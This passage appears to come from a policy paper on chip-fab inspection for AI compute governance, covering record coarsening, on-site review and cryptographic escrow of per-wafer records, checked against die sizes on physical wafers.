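Coarse entries may therefore be enough. The fab could round each cell to the nearest millimetre. Sets 1 and 3 would become 20 by 30 mm, which still fits the declaration. Set 4 would become 26 by 32 mm, which still doesn't fit. The inspector could no longer match a cell exactly to a known accelerator's. The fab could also replace each reticle code with a random one, as long as it always used the same replacement for the same reticle.

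Wasil and colleagues suggest similar limits on access, so that inspectors can check compliance without seeing everything. But the fab would prepare the simplified records itself, so the inspector needs some way to compare them with the originals. One option is to read a few complete records on the fab's premises without taking copies. Scher and colleagues have a similar rule for AI training, under which inspectors can't remove data or storage devices from the site.

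Another option is what Scher and Thiergart call cryptographic escrow. Each day, the fab would run every wafer's full record through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code, and give the inspector the codes. Changing any entry in a record would change its code, but nobody could work backwards from the code to the record. If the inspector later asked for one wafer's record, the fab would hand it over, and the inspector would recompute the code to confirm that the record hadn't changed. The fab should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone who knew most of the entries could guess the rest by trying every possibility.

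Escrow would stop the fab from rewriting a record after learning which wafer the inspector had chosen, but the fab could still have written a false record at the start. To catch that, the inspector has to compare the record with the wafer. Cell size is easy to check because the streets between dies are visible on a finished wafer, and a ruler would be enough to tell a 10 mm die from a 32 mm one. Baker reports that nuclear inspectors rely heavily on simple methods such as counting and tape measures.
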